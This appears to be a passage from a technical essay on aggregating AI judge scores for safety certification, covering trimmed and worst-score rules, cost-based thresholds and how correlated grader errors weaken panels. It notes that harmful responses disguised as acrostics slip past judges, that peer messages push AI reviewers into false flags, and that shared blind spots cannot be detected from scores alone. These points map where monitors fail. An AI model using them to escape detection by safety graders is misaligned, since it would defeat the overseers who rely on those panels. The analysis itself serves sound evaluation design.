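Robust estimation, a branch of statistics, addresses the opposite problem. It assumes that most graders are about right and limits how far a few inaccurate scores can pull the result. The median does this by using only the middle score, which is 18 in the nine-grader example. A trimmed mean drops some scores at each end and averages the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest of the nine gives 22.6.

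*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies this approach to panels of AI judges. In its model, a judge is normally right on average but sometimes returns an arbitrary score. One common cause is that the software can't read the judge's answer and records a zero. This happened in 0.59% of cases on one dataset and 3.38% on another, and the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge.

Their method replaces the mean with the geometric median. When each judge scores several qualities, its scores form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. This can expose a judge whose scores look plausible individually but odd together. For example, if the true score is 2.5 on each of two five-point scales, a judge who reports 0 and 5 is within range on both but far from the other judges. With only one score per judge, the geometric median is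 the ordinary median.

The team tested panels of three judges on general answer quality, not safety, and replaced some of the scores with faulty ones. When 30% of the judges' scores were replaced by ones that set each rated quality at random to the top or bottom of the scale, one panel's typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. On unaltered scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. The paper also reports gains of several hundredfold, but those tests allowed faulty scores far outside the scale, which a certifier would reject.

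Robust rules such as the median are a problem here because they assume that fewer than half of the graders are faulty. Acharya and colleagues created the faults themselves, one score at a time, so the remaining graders were usually a good guide to the truth. But when seven of nine graders miss a danger, the median reflects their scores and discards those of the two who found it, because a robust rule cannot distinguish a broken grader from a correct one in the minority.

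Experiments on other tasks suggest that lone dissenters are right often enough to matter. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined panels of three AI judges that decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was in conflict. Under majority voting, a panel wrongly chose a side in 27 of the conflicting cases. All three judges made the mistake in 14 of them, but in the other 13 the majority outvoted a judge who had declined to choose a side. Declaring a conflict whenever at least one judge declared one cut the share of conflicting cases decided for one side from 18.7% to 10.0%.

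In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had AI models check mathematical proofs several times, first as a whole and then in smaller parts, and rejected a proof if any check found an error. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of faulty proofs detected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. Majority voting over repeated checks made almost no difference.

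The team then read some of the apparent false alarms, where the models had rejected proofs that the benchmark listed as correct. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 8 of 10 proofs contained critical errors that the human annotators had missed. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 did, and another 9 had minor errors. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. These samples are too small to settle the general question, but they suggest that the right k depends on how good the harsh graders are, since a single objection deserves more weight when the graders are strong.

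### Dropping the highest scores first

A compromise is to drop the $f$ highest scores and average the next $k$:

$$A_{f,k} = \frac{x_{(f+1)} + \dots + x_{(f+k)}}{k} = \frac{T_{f+k} - T_f}{k}.$$

*Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020) introduced this calculation for training machine-learning models, where the values are errors on training examples. The paper's reason is that averaging the top k values dilutes outliers without removing them, while dropping the highest values removes them completely if the user knows what proportion of the data are outliers.

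Two conditions each rule out one kind of mistake in the trimmed result. If at least $f + k$ graders do not underrate the risk, every score in the average is at least $t$, so the rule can't overstate safety. If at most $f$ graders exaggerate the risk, every score in the average is at most $t$, so the rule can't cause a false alarm. When both conditions hold, the result is exactly $t$. In practice the certifier would allow a margin on each side.

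With $f = 1$ and $k = 3$, trimming drops the 62 from the nine graders' scores and averages the next three, 48, 35 and 20. The model passes with 34.3, whereas it failed with 48.3 under the ordinary k-worst average with $k = 3$. Trimming has prevented a false alarm if the 62 came from a broken grader. But if the graders who gave 62 and 48 had both found a real danger, it has discarded one of their scores and averaged the other with scores from two graders who missed the danger.

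Trimming also doesn't make a single faulty grader harmless. Suppose the grader that gave 5 breaks and reports 100 instead. The rule drops the 100, but the 62 moves into the average with the 48 and the 35, so the result rises from 34.3 to 48.3 and the model fails. Trimming does guarantee that, with at most $f$ faulty graders, the result can't exceed the k-worst average of the sound ones, whatever the faulty graders report. The top $f + j$ scores always include at least $j$ from sound graders, so the score in position $f + j$ can't be higher than the $j$-th highest sound score.

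If graders see each other's opinions, they can all exaggerate at once, exceeding any limit assumed on how many do. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six AI reviewers judged whether items were harmful, and the panel flagged an item if at least four of them did. The panel flagged 21.6% of harmless items when the reviewers answered alone, and 100% after they saw a peer's message wrongly calling the item harmful. Dropping one or two scores would not have helped, so a certifier who plans to trim should collect every score before any grader sees another's.

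Trimming can also make the rule non-convex. With $f = 1$ and $k = 1$, for example, the rule gives the second-highest score, which is not convex, as the earlier three-grader example showed. Given these problems, automatic trimming seems best suited to faults that are common and hard to investigate. If the certifier can examine the evidence behind the highest score, doing so is better than dropping the score automatically.

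### How related rules performed

Graders often give only a yes or no, and the certifier then chooses how many objections are enough to reject. Requiring one objection is the maximum rule. Requiring four is the same as using the fourth-highest score, or trimming with $f = 3$ and $k = 1$. Several teams have tested such thresholds, though more on code and mathematics than on safety.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested juries that accept code only if every member approves it. Six open-weight AI models each wrote one SQL database query for each of 82 tasks, for a total of 492. The researchers ran each query on ten databases and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query every time. The same six models then judged the queries, in every possible jury of one to six members.

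Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five judges approved few wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones. That has to happen under unanimity, since an added judge can reject a query but can't restore one that another judge rejected. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) makes the same point about repeated checks of a proof, where each extra run can add an objection but can't remove one.

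The choice of models mattered as well as the size of the jury. Juries with the two strongest models tended to separate correct from wrong queries best, and juries with weaker models often ranked near the bottom. The study did not compare unanimity with other voting thresholds, so it doesn't show whether requiring two objections would have been better than requiring one.

*Beyond Consensus* compared thresholds for how many of its 14 AI judges had to object before feedback was rejected. The judges assessed AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. The judges were too agreeable, and most caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected worked best. It caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority voting, and accepted 95.5% of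 valid feedback. The largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback fell from 4.8% to 2.8%.

So the best rule lay between a single veto and a majority, but it still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. The researchers also needed human labels to find the threshold of four. A certifier with different judges could not assume that four of 14 would still be the best threshold.

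Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) compare minimums and averages more directly in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three features: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor and the agent depend on different technology, and how hard the evidence is to alter. For each of the 64 possible combinations of grades, a formula calculates the chance that the audit finds and reports a fault, taking the worst of four types of fault. The authors chose the formula's inputs themselves, so this is a study of a model, not of real audits.

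Here a high grade is good, so taking the minimum is equivalent to taking the maximum risk score. The authors rescaled each rule's output and the calculated assurance to run from 0 to 1, then counted how often each rule gave an audit too much or too little credit. They did not test a rule between the minimum and the mean, but their formula can be used to calculate the result for the average of the two lowest grades (the k-worst average with $k = 2$).

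| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (k = 1) | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average of the two lowest (k = 2) | 76.6% | 6.3% |
| Mean (k = 3) | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full credit only for three top grades | 0% | 35.9% |

A weighted sum gave too much credit in 90.6% of combinations, almost as often as the mean. The last row shows why a rule shouldn't be judged by that column alone, because a rule that gives nearly every audit a zero will rarely give too much credit. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read and shows which feature is weakest.

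The jump between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ is large because, in this model, an audit with worthless evidence finds nothing in the worst case, however independent the auditor is. Averaging in a second grade therefore nearly always gives too much credit. But when nine graders estimate the same risk, a low score from one doesn't cancel what another has found. So the comparison is a good argument for using the minimum when an AI model has to pass several separate requirements, and a weaker one when several graders assess the same requirement.

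The best number of scores to count also depends on the inputs. When the authors varied how strongly an auditor's failures coincide with the agent's for different faults, the minimum gave too much credit in 31.1% of cases and the mean in 92.0%. When they assumed that an organisation auditing itself had a small chance of reporting a fault, the mean ranked audits by worst-case assurance better than the minimum did.

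Only a few systems have applied a graded worst-case rule to numerical scores. One is *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which chooses among several answers from a language model. It lowers the value of an answer when people or scoring models disagree about it. When there are several scoring models, it gives extra weight to the lowest of their values and applies the largest of their disagreement penalties.

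In a test with human raters, a version that broke near-ties in favour of the least disputed answer had an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the answer with the best average score. CVaR over the worst tenth of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62. Most of the gain came on prompts where people disagreed. The average rating rose by 1.037 in the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement and by 0.125 in the fifth with the least.

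These results show that caution about disagreement need not lower average quality. They are less informative about k, because CVaR was used there only to report results across prompts, not to combine graders. A separate test did combine three scoring models, and DARC's choices scored better than the baseline's on 296 of 500 prompts and worse on 36. But the same three models chose the answers and judged them, which accounts for some of the improvement.

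### One formula behind several cautious rules

The mean, the maximum and rules that penalise disagreement look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. They wrote it for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and treat a low reward as bad. With the sign reversed for risk scores, it is

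$$R_\beta = \max_w \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i - \beta \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \ln(n w_i) \right\} = \beta \ln\left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{x_i/\beta} \right).$$

An imaginary opponent chooses the weight $w_i$ on each grader, with the weights adding up to 1, to make the combined risk as high as possible. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The opponent does best by weighting each grader in proportion to $e^{x_i/\beta}$, and substituting those weights gives the expression on the right.

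If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for unequal weights keeps them equal, so the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears, all the weight goes to the harshest grader and the result is the maximum. In between, expanding the formula gives the mean plus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ plus further terms, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. Dropping the further terms gives the rule that penalises disagreement, which is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

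For the nine graders, whose mean is 25, whose highest score is 62 and whose variance is 329.6, the exact formula and the variance rule give these results:

| β | Exact formula | Mean plus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 34.7 | 33.2 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 53.3 | 66.2 |

The last result, 66.2, is higher than any grader's score, so no weighting of these nine graders could produce it. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw in the variance rule. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small panel. With nine graders, their formula gives a relative error of about 50%.

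The k-worst average isn't a case of this formula, but its capped-weight form, given earlier, describes a similar contest in which the opponent can depart from equal weights without penalty but can give no grader a weight above $1/k$. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether extreme weightings should be impossible or only penalized.

For certification, a cap stated as a number of graders is easier to explain than a value of $\beta$, and it keeps the k-grader guarantee in full. If $k$ of $n$ graders do not underrate the risk, the exact formula above guarantees only that the result is at least $t - \beta \ln(n/k)$. With three of nine graders and $\beta = 10$, it could be 11 points too low. However, the formula responds smoothly to every score, while the k-worst average ignores changes to scores below the top k unless they move a score into the top k. Hahami and colleagues recommend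 CVaR as an alternative when the distribution has heavy tails, where a few extreme values would dominate the exponentials.

### Setting k from the cost of each mistake

The certifier can choose k by estimating how often each value would lead to certifying an unsafe model or rejecting a safe one, then weighting each mistake by how serious it is. This requires a set of held-out models whose true risk is known from a source more reliable than the graders.

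Suppose every dangerous model has a true risk of 80 and every acceptable one a true risk of 20. Nine graders each score every model as either 80, which counts as an alarm, or 20. Past results show that a grader raises an alarm on 30% of dangerous models and 5% of acceptable ones. For now, assume that graders err independently. Shared errors would let more dangerous models through.

The certifier first works out how many alarms fail the model at each $k$. With $m \le k$ alarms, the k-worst average is $20 + 60m/k$. At a limit of 40, the model fails if $m$ is more than a third of $k$. One alarm is enough when $k$ is 1 or 2, and two are needed when $k$ is 3, 4 or 5. The nine possible values of $k$ give only four different rules.

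The error rates follow from the binomial distribution. The chance that none of the nine graders flags a dangerous model is $0.7^9$, or 4.0%. The chance that at least one flags an acceptable model is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37.0%.

The certifier then needs to know what share of submitted models are dangerous, here 10%, and how much worse it is to certify a dangerous model than to fail an acceptable one. The last two columns show the weighted total of errors per 100 models, counting each false alarm as 1 and each dangerous model that passes as 10 or 50.

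| Alarms needed | k | Dangerous models passed | Acceptable models failed | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 4.0% | 37.0% | 37.3 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 3–5 | 19.6% | 7.1% | 26.0 | 104.4 |
| 3 | 6–8 | 46.3% | 0.8% | 47.0 | 232.2 |
| 4 | 9 | 73.0% | 0.1% | 73.0 | 364.9 |

The best k is 3, 4 or 5 at a ratio of 10 to 1, and 1 or 2 at 50 to 1. The mean is the worst choice at either ratio because it passes nearly three-quarters of the dangerous models.

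The choice changes where it does because of how many acceptable and dangerous models receive each number of alarms. Of every 100 models submitted, about 26.9 acceptable ones and 1.6 dangerous ones will receive exactly one alarm. Failing all of them is worthwhile only if passing a dangerous model is more than about 17 times as bad as failing an acceptable one. Among models with exactly two alarms, there are only 2.1 acceptable ones for each dangerous one, so failing those is worthwhile if passing a dangerous model is more than about 2.1 times as bad.

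Of the values from 3 to 5, $k = 4$ leaves the most margin. With $k = 3$, one alarm gives exactly 40, so the model would fail if the other graders gave 21 instead of 20. With $k = 4$, one alarm gives 35 and two give 50, so small changes don't affect the verdict.

A correct verdict can still come with a score that is too low. When two graders find the danger and $k = 4$, the certifier rightly fails the model but reports a risk of 50 when the true risk is 80. If buyers or regulators will use the score itself, the certifier needs a $k$ small enough for the guarantee to hold, which is at most 2 in this example.

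Certifiers who don't want to put a number on the harm of passing a dangerous model can cap the rate of one mistake and minimise the other, which is the Neyman–Pearson approach. In this example, only $k = 1$ or 2 keeps the share of dangerous models passed within a 5% cap, with false alarms for 37% of acceptable models. A 10% cap on false alarms allows rules that require two or more alarms, and the best of these misses 19.6% of dangerous models.

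Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used such a cap when AI models screened mathematical proofs for human experts. They limited the share of valid proofs rejected because valid proofs are rare and valuable. In four of six tests, a single AI judgement per proof rejected too many valid proofs to meet a cap of 5%. In one of those four, on a set of competition problems, repeated judgements with a tuned voting threshold met the cap and caught 38.4% of invalid proofs.

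The team then had one AI component propose specific errors and another check whether each was real and serious. This raised the share caught to 70.4% at the same 5% cap. Changing a threshold reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other, whereas checking the objections reduced both. A safety certifier can similarly investigate lone alarms. In the worked example at 10 to 1, passing the 28.4 models with exactly one alarm does as much harm as about 15.6 false alarms. An investigation that always reached the right answer would therefore be worth doing for each of these models if its burden were less than about 0.55 of a false alarm.

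The best k depends on the graders' error rates, so a poor estimate of those rates can lead to the wrong choice. If each grader caught 60% of dangerous models instead of 30%, the best k at 10 to 1 would rise from 3–5 to 6–8, because enough graders would notice a danger that the certifier could require more agreement. With 20 dangerous models in the calibration set, an estimated miss rate near 20% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the certifier should check whether an error of that size would change the best k.

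A panel designed to avoid calling harmful responses safe still needs to be checked for the opposite error. MLCommons, an industry consortium, designed the judges for its safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025) to minimise how often they call a harmful response safe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the consortium's later benchmark of attacks on models' safeguards, found that AI judges tended to call safe responses unsafe. A certifier who has error rates only for single responses would also have to convert them into rates for whole models before using them to set k.

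## What correlated errors do to a worst-score rule

The calculation of the best k assumed that graders err independently. When graders tend to miss the same dangers, a worst-score rule gives much less protection than that calculation suggests, and an error that all of them make goes undetected for any k.

### Shared error passes straight through

Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the k-worst average, so the earlier split of each score into true risk, shared error and individual error, $x_i = t + s + u_i$, gives

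$$A_k(x) = t + s + A_k(u).$$

The choice of k affects only the last term. Since the individual errors average to zero, the panel's mean is $t + s$, and $A_k(u)$ is the distance between the k-worst average and that mean, which is the safety margin the rule adds. The rule overstates safety exactly when the graders' shared leniency is larger than this margin, that is, when $-s > A_k(u)$.

In the nine-grader example, the mean is 25, and the margin above it is 37 points for $k = 1$ and 23.3 points for $k = 3$. If the true risk is 45, the shared error is −20, and both rules still give a result above 45. Suppose nine other graders give the same model 29, 28, 27, 26, 25, 24, 23, 22 and 21. Their mean and shared error are the same, but the margin is only 4 points for $k = 1$ and 3 points for $k = 3$. With a limit of 40, the model passes under every $k$, even though its true risk is 45.

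The second panel is as wrong as the first on average and loses the protection only because its members agree, which is awkward for a safety rule. If all of a model's harmful responses used the acrostic disguise that Yang and colleagues' seven judges handled worst, even the best of those judges would catch at most a seventh of the responses.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

A certifier might hope to estimate $s$ from the scores and subtract it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this is impossible without outside information. Take any number $h$, and suppose that the true risk is really $t + h$ and the shared error is $s - h$. Each grader's score is then

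$$(t + h) + (s - h) + u_i = t + s + u_i = x_i,$$

which is the score that the grader gave before. The two situations produce identical scores, so they also produce the same mean, k-sum, spread and result on any statistical test. The panel that scored between 21 and 29 would look the same if the true risk were 25 and the graders shared no error.

Afrin and Shihab wrote their proof for judges of answer quality and let $h$ differ from one response to the next, so adding test items doesn't solve the problem. A panel that is accurate on plain requests but misses disguised ones can give a model the same thousand scores that a panel accurate on both would give a safer model.

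A certifier can't use correlations between graders' scores to separate the two cases either. Two graders may give high scores to the same models because those models are dangerous, or because both graders overreact to the same harmless feature. The covariance of their scores across models is the variance of $t + s$, and a certifier who doesn't know how much true risk varies can't tell how much of that variance comes from shared error.

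To learn more about the graders' errors, the certifier needs an outside measurement of risk or an assumption strong enough to replace one. For example, if the certifier assumes that one grader is exactly right, subtracting that grader's score from any other grader's score gives the other grader's error. But the certifier can't confirm this assumption from the scores.

Unanimity has the same weakness. A unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They suggest checking whether the panel disagrees less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would. After allowing for easy questions and unequal advisers, a shortfall is evidence that the advisers' errors are linked. This check requires a figure for each adviser's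 accuracy from a source other than the panel's own verdicts.

### How correlation shrinks the safety margin

Most errors are neither fully shared nor fully individual. The one-factor Gaussian model covers the range between them with a single number, the error correlation $\rho$:

$$e_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each grader's error, $Z$ is a random draw that all graders share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is grader $i$'s own draw. The draws are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any two graders' errors then have correlation $\rho$. The errors are independent at $\rho = 0$ and identical at $\rho = 1$.

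The shared draw moves every score equally, so it drops out of the distance between the k-worst average and the mean. Only the individual draws are left, and the model multiplies them by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. *A Statistical Model with Qualitative Input* (2017) derives this scaling for the expected value of each ranked score, which gives

$$\text{expected margin} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is the expected average of the $k$ highest of $n$ independent standard normal draws. For nine draws, the three highest have expected values of 1.485, 0.932 and 0.572. So $c_1$ is about 1.49, and $c_3$ is their average, about 1.00.

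The next table gives the margin, in standard deviations of one grader's error, and the chance that each rule's score falls below the true risk. Both are calculated assuming that the graders are right on average.

| ρ | Margin, k = 1 | Margin, k = 3 | Chance of understating risk, k = 1 | Chance of understating risk, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 10% | 18% |
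| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 31% | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The mean understates the risk half the time at every value of $\rho$, so a worst-score rule understates it less often unless the correlation is perfect. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the margin by less than a third but raises the maximum rule's failure rate about fiftyfold, because the smaller margin must also cover the error the graders share.

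Three of the figures for $k = 1$ can be worked out by hand. The maximum rule understates the risk only when all nine graders do. At $\rho = 0$ the graders err independently, each with a one-half chance of understating the risk, so the chance that all nine do is $1/2^9$, or about 0.2%. At $\rho = 1$ all nine make the same error, so the chance is 50%. At $\rho = 0.5$ the shared and individual draws have equal weight, so all nine graders understate the risk when $-Z$ is larger than every $\varepsilon_i$. Because $-Z$ and the nine $\varepsilon_i$ are ten independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance is exactly 10%.

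The same argument gives a failure rate of $1/(n+1)$ for a panel of $n$ graders at $\rho = 0.5$. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% would therefore mean going from nine graders to 99. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, show that for large panels the failure rate falls like $n^{1-1/\rho}$, apart from logarithmic factors. At $\rho = 0.9$ the exponent is about −0.11, so adding graders helps very little. Going from nine graders to 100 reduces the failure rate only from 31% to about 20%.

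#### Adding a shared lenient bias

Those figures are optimistic, because they assume that the graders are too harsh as often as they are too lenient. Suppose that every grader also tends to underrate risk by a fixed amount, perhaps because they all use a definition of harm that leaves something out. The chance that all nine underrate the risk becomes:

| ρ | No bias | Bias of half a standard deviation | Bias of one standard deviation |
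|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 51% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 84% |

If one standard deviation is 10 points, a lenient bias of 5 points raises the failure rate from 10% to 25% at $\rho = 0.5$. The top row shows that correlation can miss shared error. Correlation measures only how errors vary together around their averages, so a fixed bias doesn't change it. A panel with $\rho = 0$ can still be wrong in the same direction about every model.

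#### Panels that look the same

The Gaussian model also shows how little a panel's disagreement reveals. Measure disagreement by the average squared distance between a grader's score and the panel's mean. If the graders have no fixed biases of their own, Afrin and Shihab's formulas for the expected disagreement and for the variance of the mean's error are

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\rho) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right).$$

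They add up to $\sigma^2$. For graders of a given accuracy, then, any reduction in disagreement due to correlation reappears in full as error in the mean. The difficulty is that a certifier with only the scores doesn't know $\sigma$. These three panels of nine all have an expected disagreement of 44.4:

| One grader's typical error | ρ | Typical error of the mean | Margin, k = 1 | Chance of understating risk, k = 1 |
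|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 points | 0 | 2.4 points | 10.5 points | 0.2% |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 7.5 points | 10.5 points | 10% |
| 22.4 points | 0.9 | 21.3 points | 10.5 points | 31% |

The margin depends only on the individual errors, so all three panels have the same margin. A certifier who tuned k to the observed spread of scores would choose the same k for all three, even though the last panel fails about 160 times as often as the first.

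### Common causes and the floor on missed dangers

In the Gaussian model, the chance that every grader misses a danger falls slowly to zero as the panel grows. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) derives the same kind of slow decline for the chance that every loan in a portfolio defaults, given any individual default rate between 0 and 1. But adding graders doesn't help with a blind spot that all of them share. If no grader on the panel can read Chinese acrostics, and nobody would recruit one who can, the hundredth grader will miss the same acrostics as the first.

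Engineers faced this problem in machinery with backups, where a second pump is of little use against a flood that disables both. The beta-factor model, which Ghanem and Al-Bander trace to a 1975 paper by Karl Fleming, divides a component's failures into common-cause failures and independent ones, and $\beta$ is the common-cause share. Fleming also co-wrote a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989).

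For a panel of graders, suppose that a common cause hides a share $\gamma$ of dangers from everyone, and that each grader misses each remaining danger independently with probability $q$. One grader's miss rate $p$ and the panel's all-miss rate are

$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q, \qquad P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q^n.$$

As $n$ grows, $q^n$ approaches zero and the all-miss rate approaches $\gamma = \beta p$. Adding more graders with the same blind spot cannot reduce the rate below $\gamma$.

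Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to AI auditors that share components with the system they audit, such as a model family, training data, tools or a hosting service. If each shared component independently causes a common miss with probability $\gamma_c$, the probability of at least one common miss is one minus the product of the terms $1 - \gamma_c$. Two components at 3% and 2% would produce a floor of 4.9% on the panel's miss rate. They assume beta factors of 0.90 for an auditor with the same model and tools as its target, 0.70 for a different version of the model, 0.46 for a different vendor and 0.05 for a mix of vendors plus a fixed, non-AI check. With a 10% miss rate per auditor, the floors are 9.0%, 7.0%, 4.6% and 0.5%, and panels of three or four auditors come close to them.

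Although most of the inputs are again assumptions, these floors are a good reason to add different kinds of graders before adding more of the same kind. If two graders each had a 10% miss rate and their errors were independent, only 1% of dangers would get past both, which is better than any number of graders with a 4.6% floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that such a pair is an ideal. In their model, 4.9% of faults get past both a target and an auditor from different vendors, and 1.4% still do at the most independent grade.

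#### What a unanimous all-clear is worth

Suppose that 10% of submitted models contain some danger. Each grader misses it 10% of the time and wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of safe models. An all-clear from one grader lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%. If nine independent graders all give the all-clear, the chance falls to about one in six billion. But if the nine have a common-cause floor of 4.64%, meaning that a shared cause makes them all miss the danger that often, it falls only to 0.8%, so the other eight graders add very little.

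#### A different best k

Common causes also change which k is best. In the earlier worked example, the nine graders erred independently, and each missed 70% of dangerous models. Now suppose that a common cause gives their misses a correlation of 0.3, while their false alarms stay independent. The formulas then give a floor of 41.2%, with each grader missing 49% of the remaining dangerous models.

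| Alarms needed | k | Dangerous models passed, independent misses | Dangerous models passed, common cause | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 74.6 | 239.6 |
| 2 | 3–5 | 19.6% | 42.2% | 48.6 | 217.3 |
| 3 | 6–8 | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.7 | 230.3 |
| 4 | 9 | 73.0% | 55.0% | 55.0 | 274.9 |

In the common-cause case, the best k rises from 3–5 to 6–8 at a cost ratio of 10 to 1, and from 1–2 to 3–5 at 50 to 1. Shared blind spots favour a less cautious rule because the harshest rule still fails 37% of acceptable models but now catches few dangerous ones that a milder rule would miss. No grader has raised an alarm about most of the dangerous models that get through. A certifier who lowers k because they suspect shared error may therefore fail more acceptable models with little gain in safety. If the graders also share their false alarms, harsh rules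 fail fewer acceptable models, and the balance shifts back towards them.

#### Graders with nothing in common but the task

Systems can fail from a common cause even when they share no parts. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount a 1980s experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

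Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled such coincident errors probabilistically, starting from the idea that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a grader misses a particular danger, and suppose that, for any given danger, graders miss it independently. Averaged over dangers, the chance that all $n$ graders miss is $E[\theta^n]$. This is at least $(E[\theta])^n$, the rate if all dangers were equally difficult. For two graders, the difference equals the variance of $\theta$.

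Suppose each grader misses 5% of ordinary dangers and 55% of subtle ones, and one danger in ten is subtle, so the overall miss rate is 10%. Nine graders that found all dangers equally difficult would all miss one in a billion, but these nine all miss about one in 2,200. Adding graders would keep lowering that rate toward zero, because each new grader has some chance of finding even a subtle danger. If some dangers were impossible to find ($\theta = 1$), the rate could not fall below their share of all dangers.

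*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends this theory to versions built by different methods and shows that using different methods makes the versions less likely to fail together. For a safety panel, this suggests combining methods that are likely to fail on different cases, such as human red-teaming and automated tests, instead of using several AI judges that read the same transcripts.

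### Why pairwise correlation does not settle the matter

A certifier can test the graders on known dangers and calculate how strongly each pair's misses correlate. These correlations are useful, but they don't determine how often all the graders miss the same danger. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a short proof using three models that each get half their questions wrong.

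| Number of models wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Case B | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

When one or two models are wrong, each model is equally likely to be among them. In case A, a given pair is wrong together on a third of the questions with two errors, which is a quarter of all questions. In case B, a pair is wrong together only when all three models are, which is also on a quarter of all questions. Both cases therefore have the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations, which are zero. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in case B and never in case A. Any formula that uses only pairwise figures gives the same result for both cases. Adding independent models extends the proof to larger panels.

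The gap remains large with realistic numbers. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models in which each auditor misses 10% of faults and any two auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.4375. They took that correlation from a measured panel of AI judges. At that level, averaging nine auditors reduces error only as much as averaging two independent ones would. One model has a common cause. In the other, a fault's difficulty varies smoothly according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.129 and 1.157. Beta distributions are a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to the beta factor.

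| Auditors | All miss, common cause | All miss, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |
| 100 | 4.64% | 0.06% |

The figures for 100 auditors follow from the same formulas. The models were matched for one and two auditors, so they agree there, but for nine auditors they differ by a factor of five. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study. They now describe 4.64% as the highest floor that the pairwise figures allow when the auditors are interchangeable. The true floor could be anywhere from zero to 4.64%. To find out where it is, a certifier has to record how often three or more graders miss the same danger.

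Fitting a Gaussian model to the correlation is a common shortcut, but it can badly underestimate how often every model in a large panel misses. Chen shows that the fit is exact for two models. If a common cause exists, however, the true all-miss rate levels off as models are added while the fitted rate keeps falling to zero, so the ratio between them grows without limit. In his tests on competition mathematics, all 67 models failed together about 2.5 times as often as the fitted Gaussian predicted.

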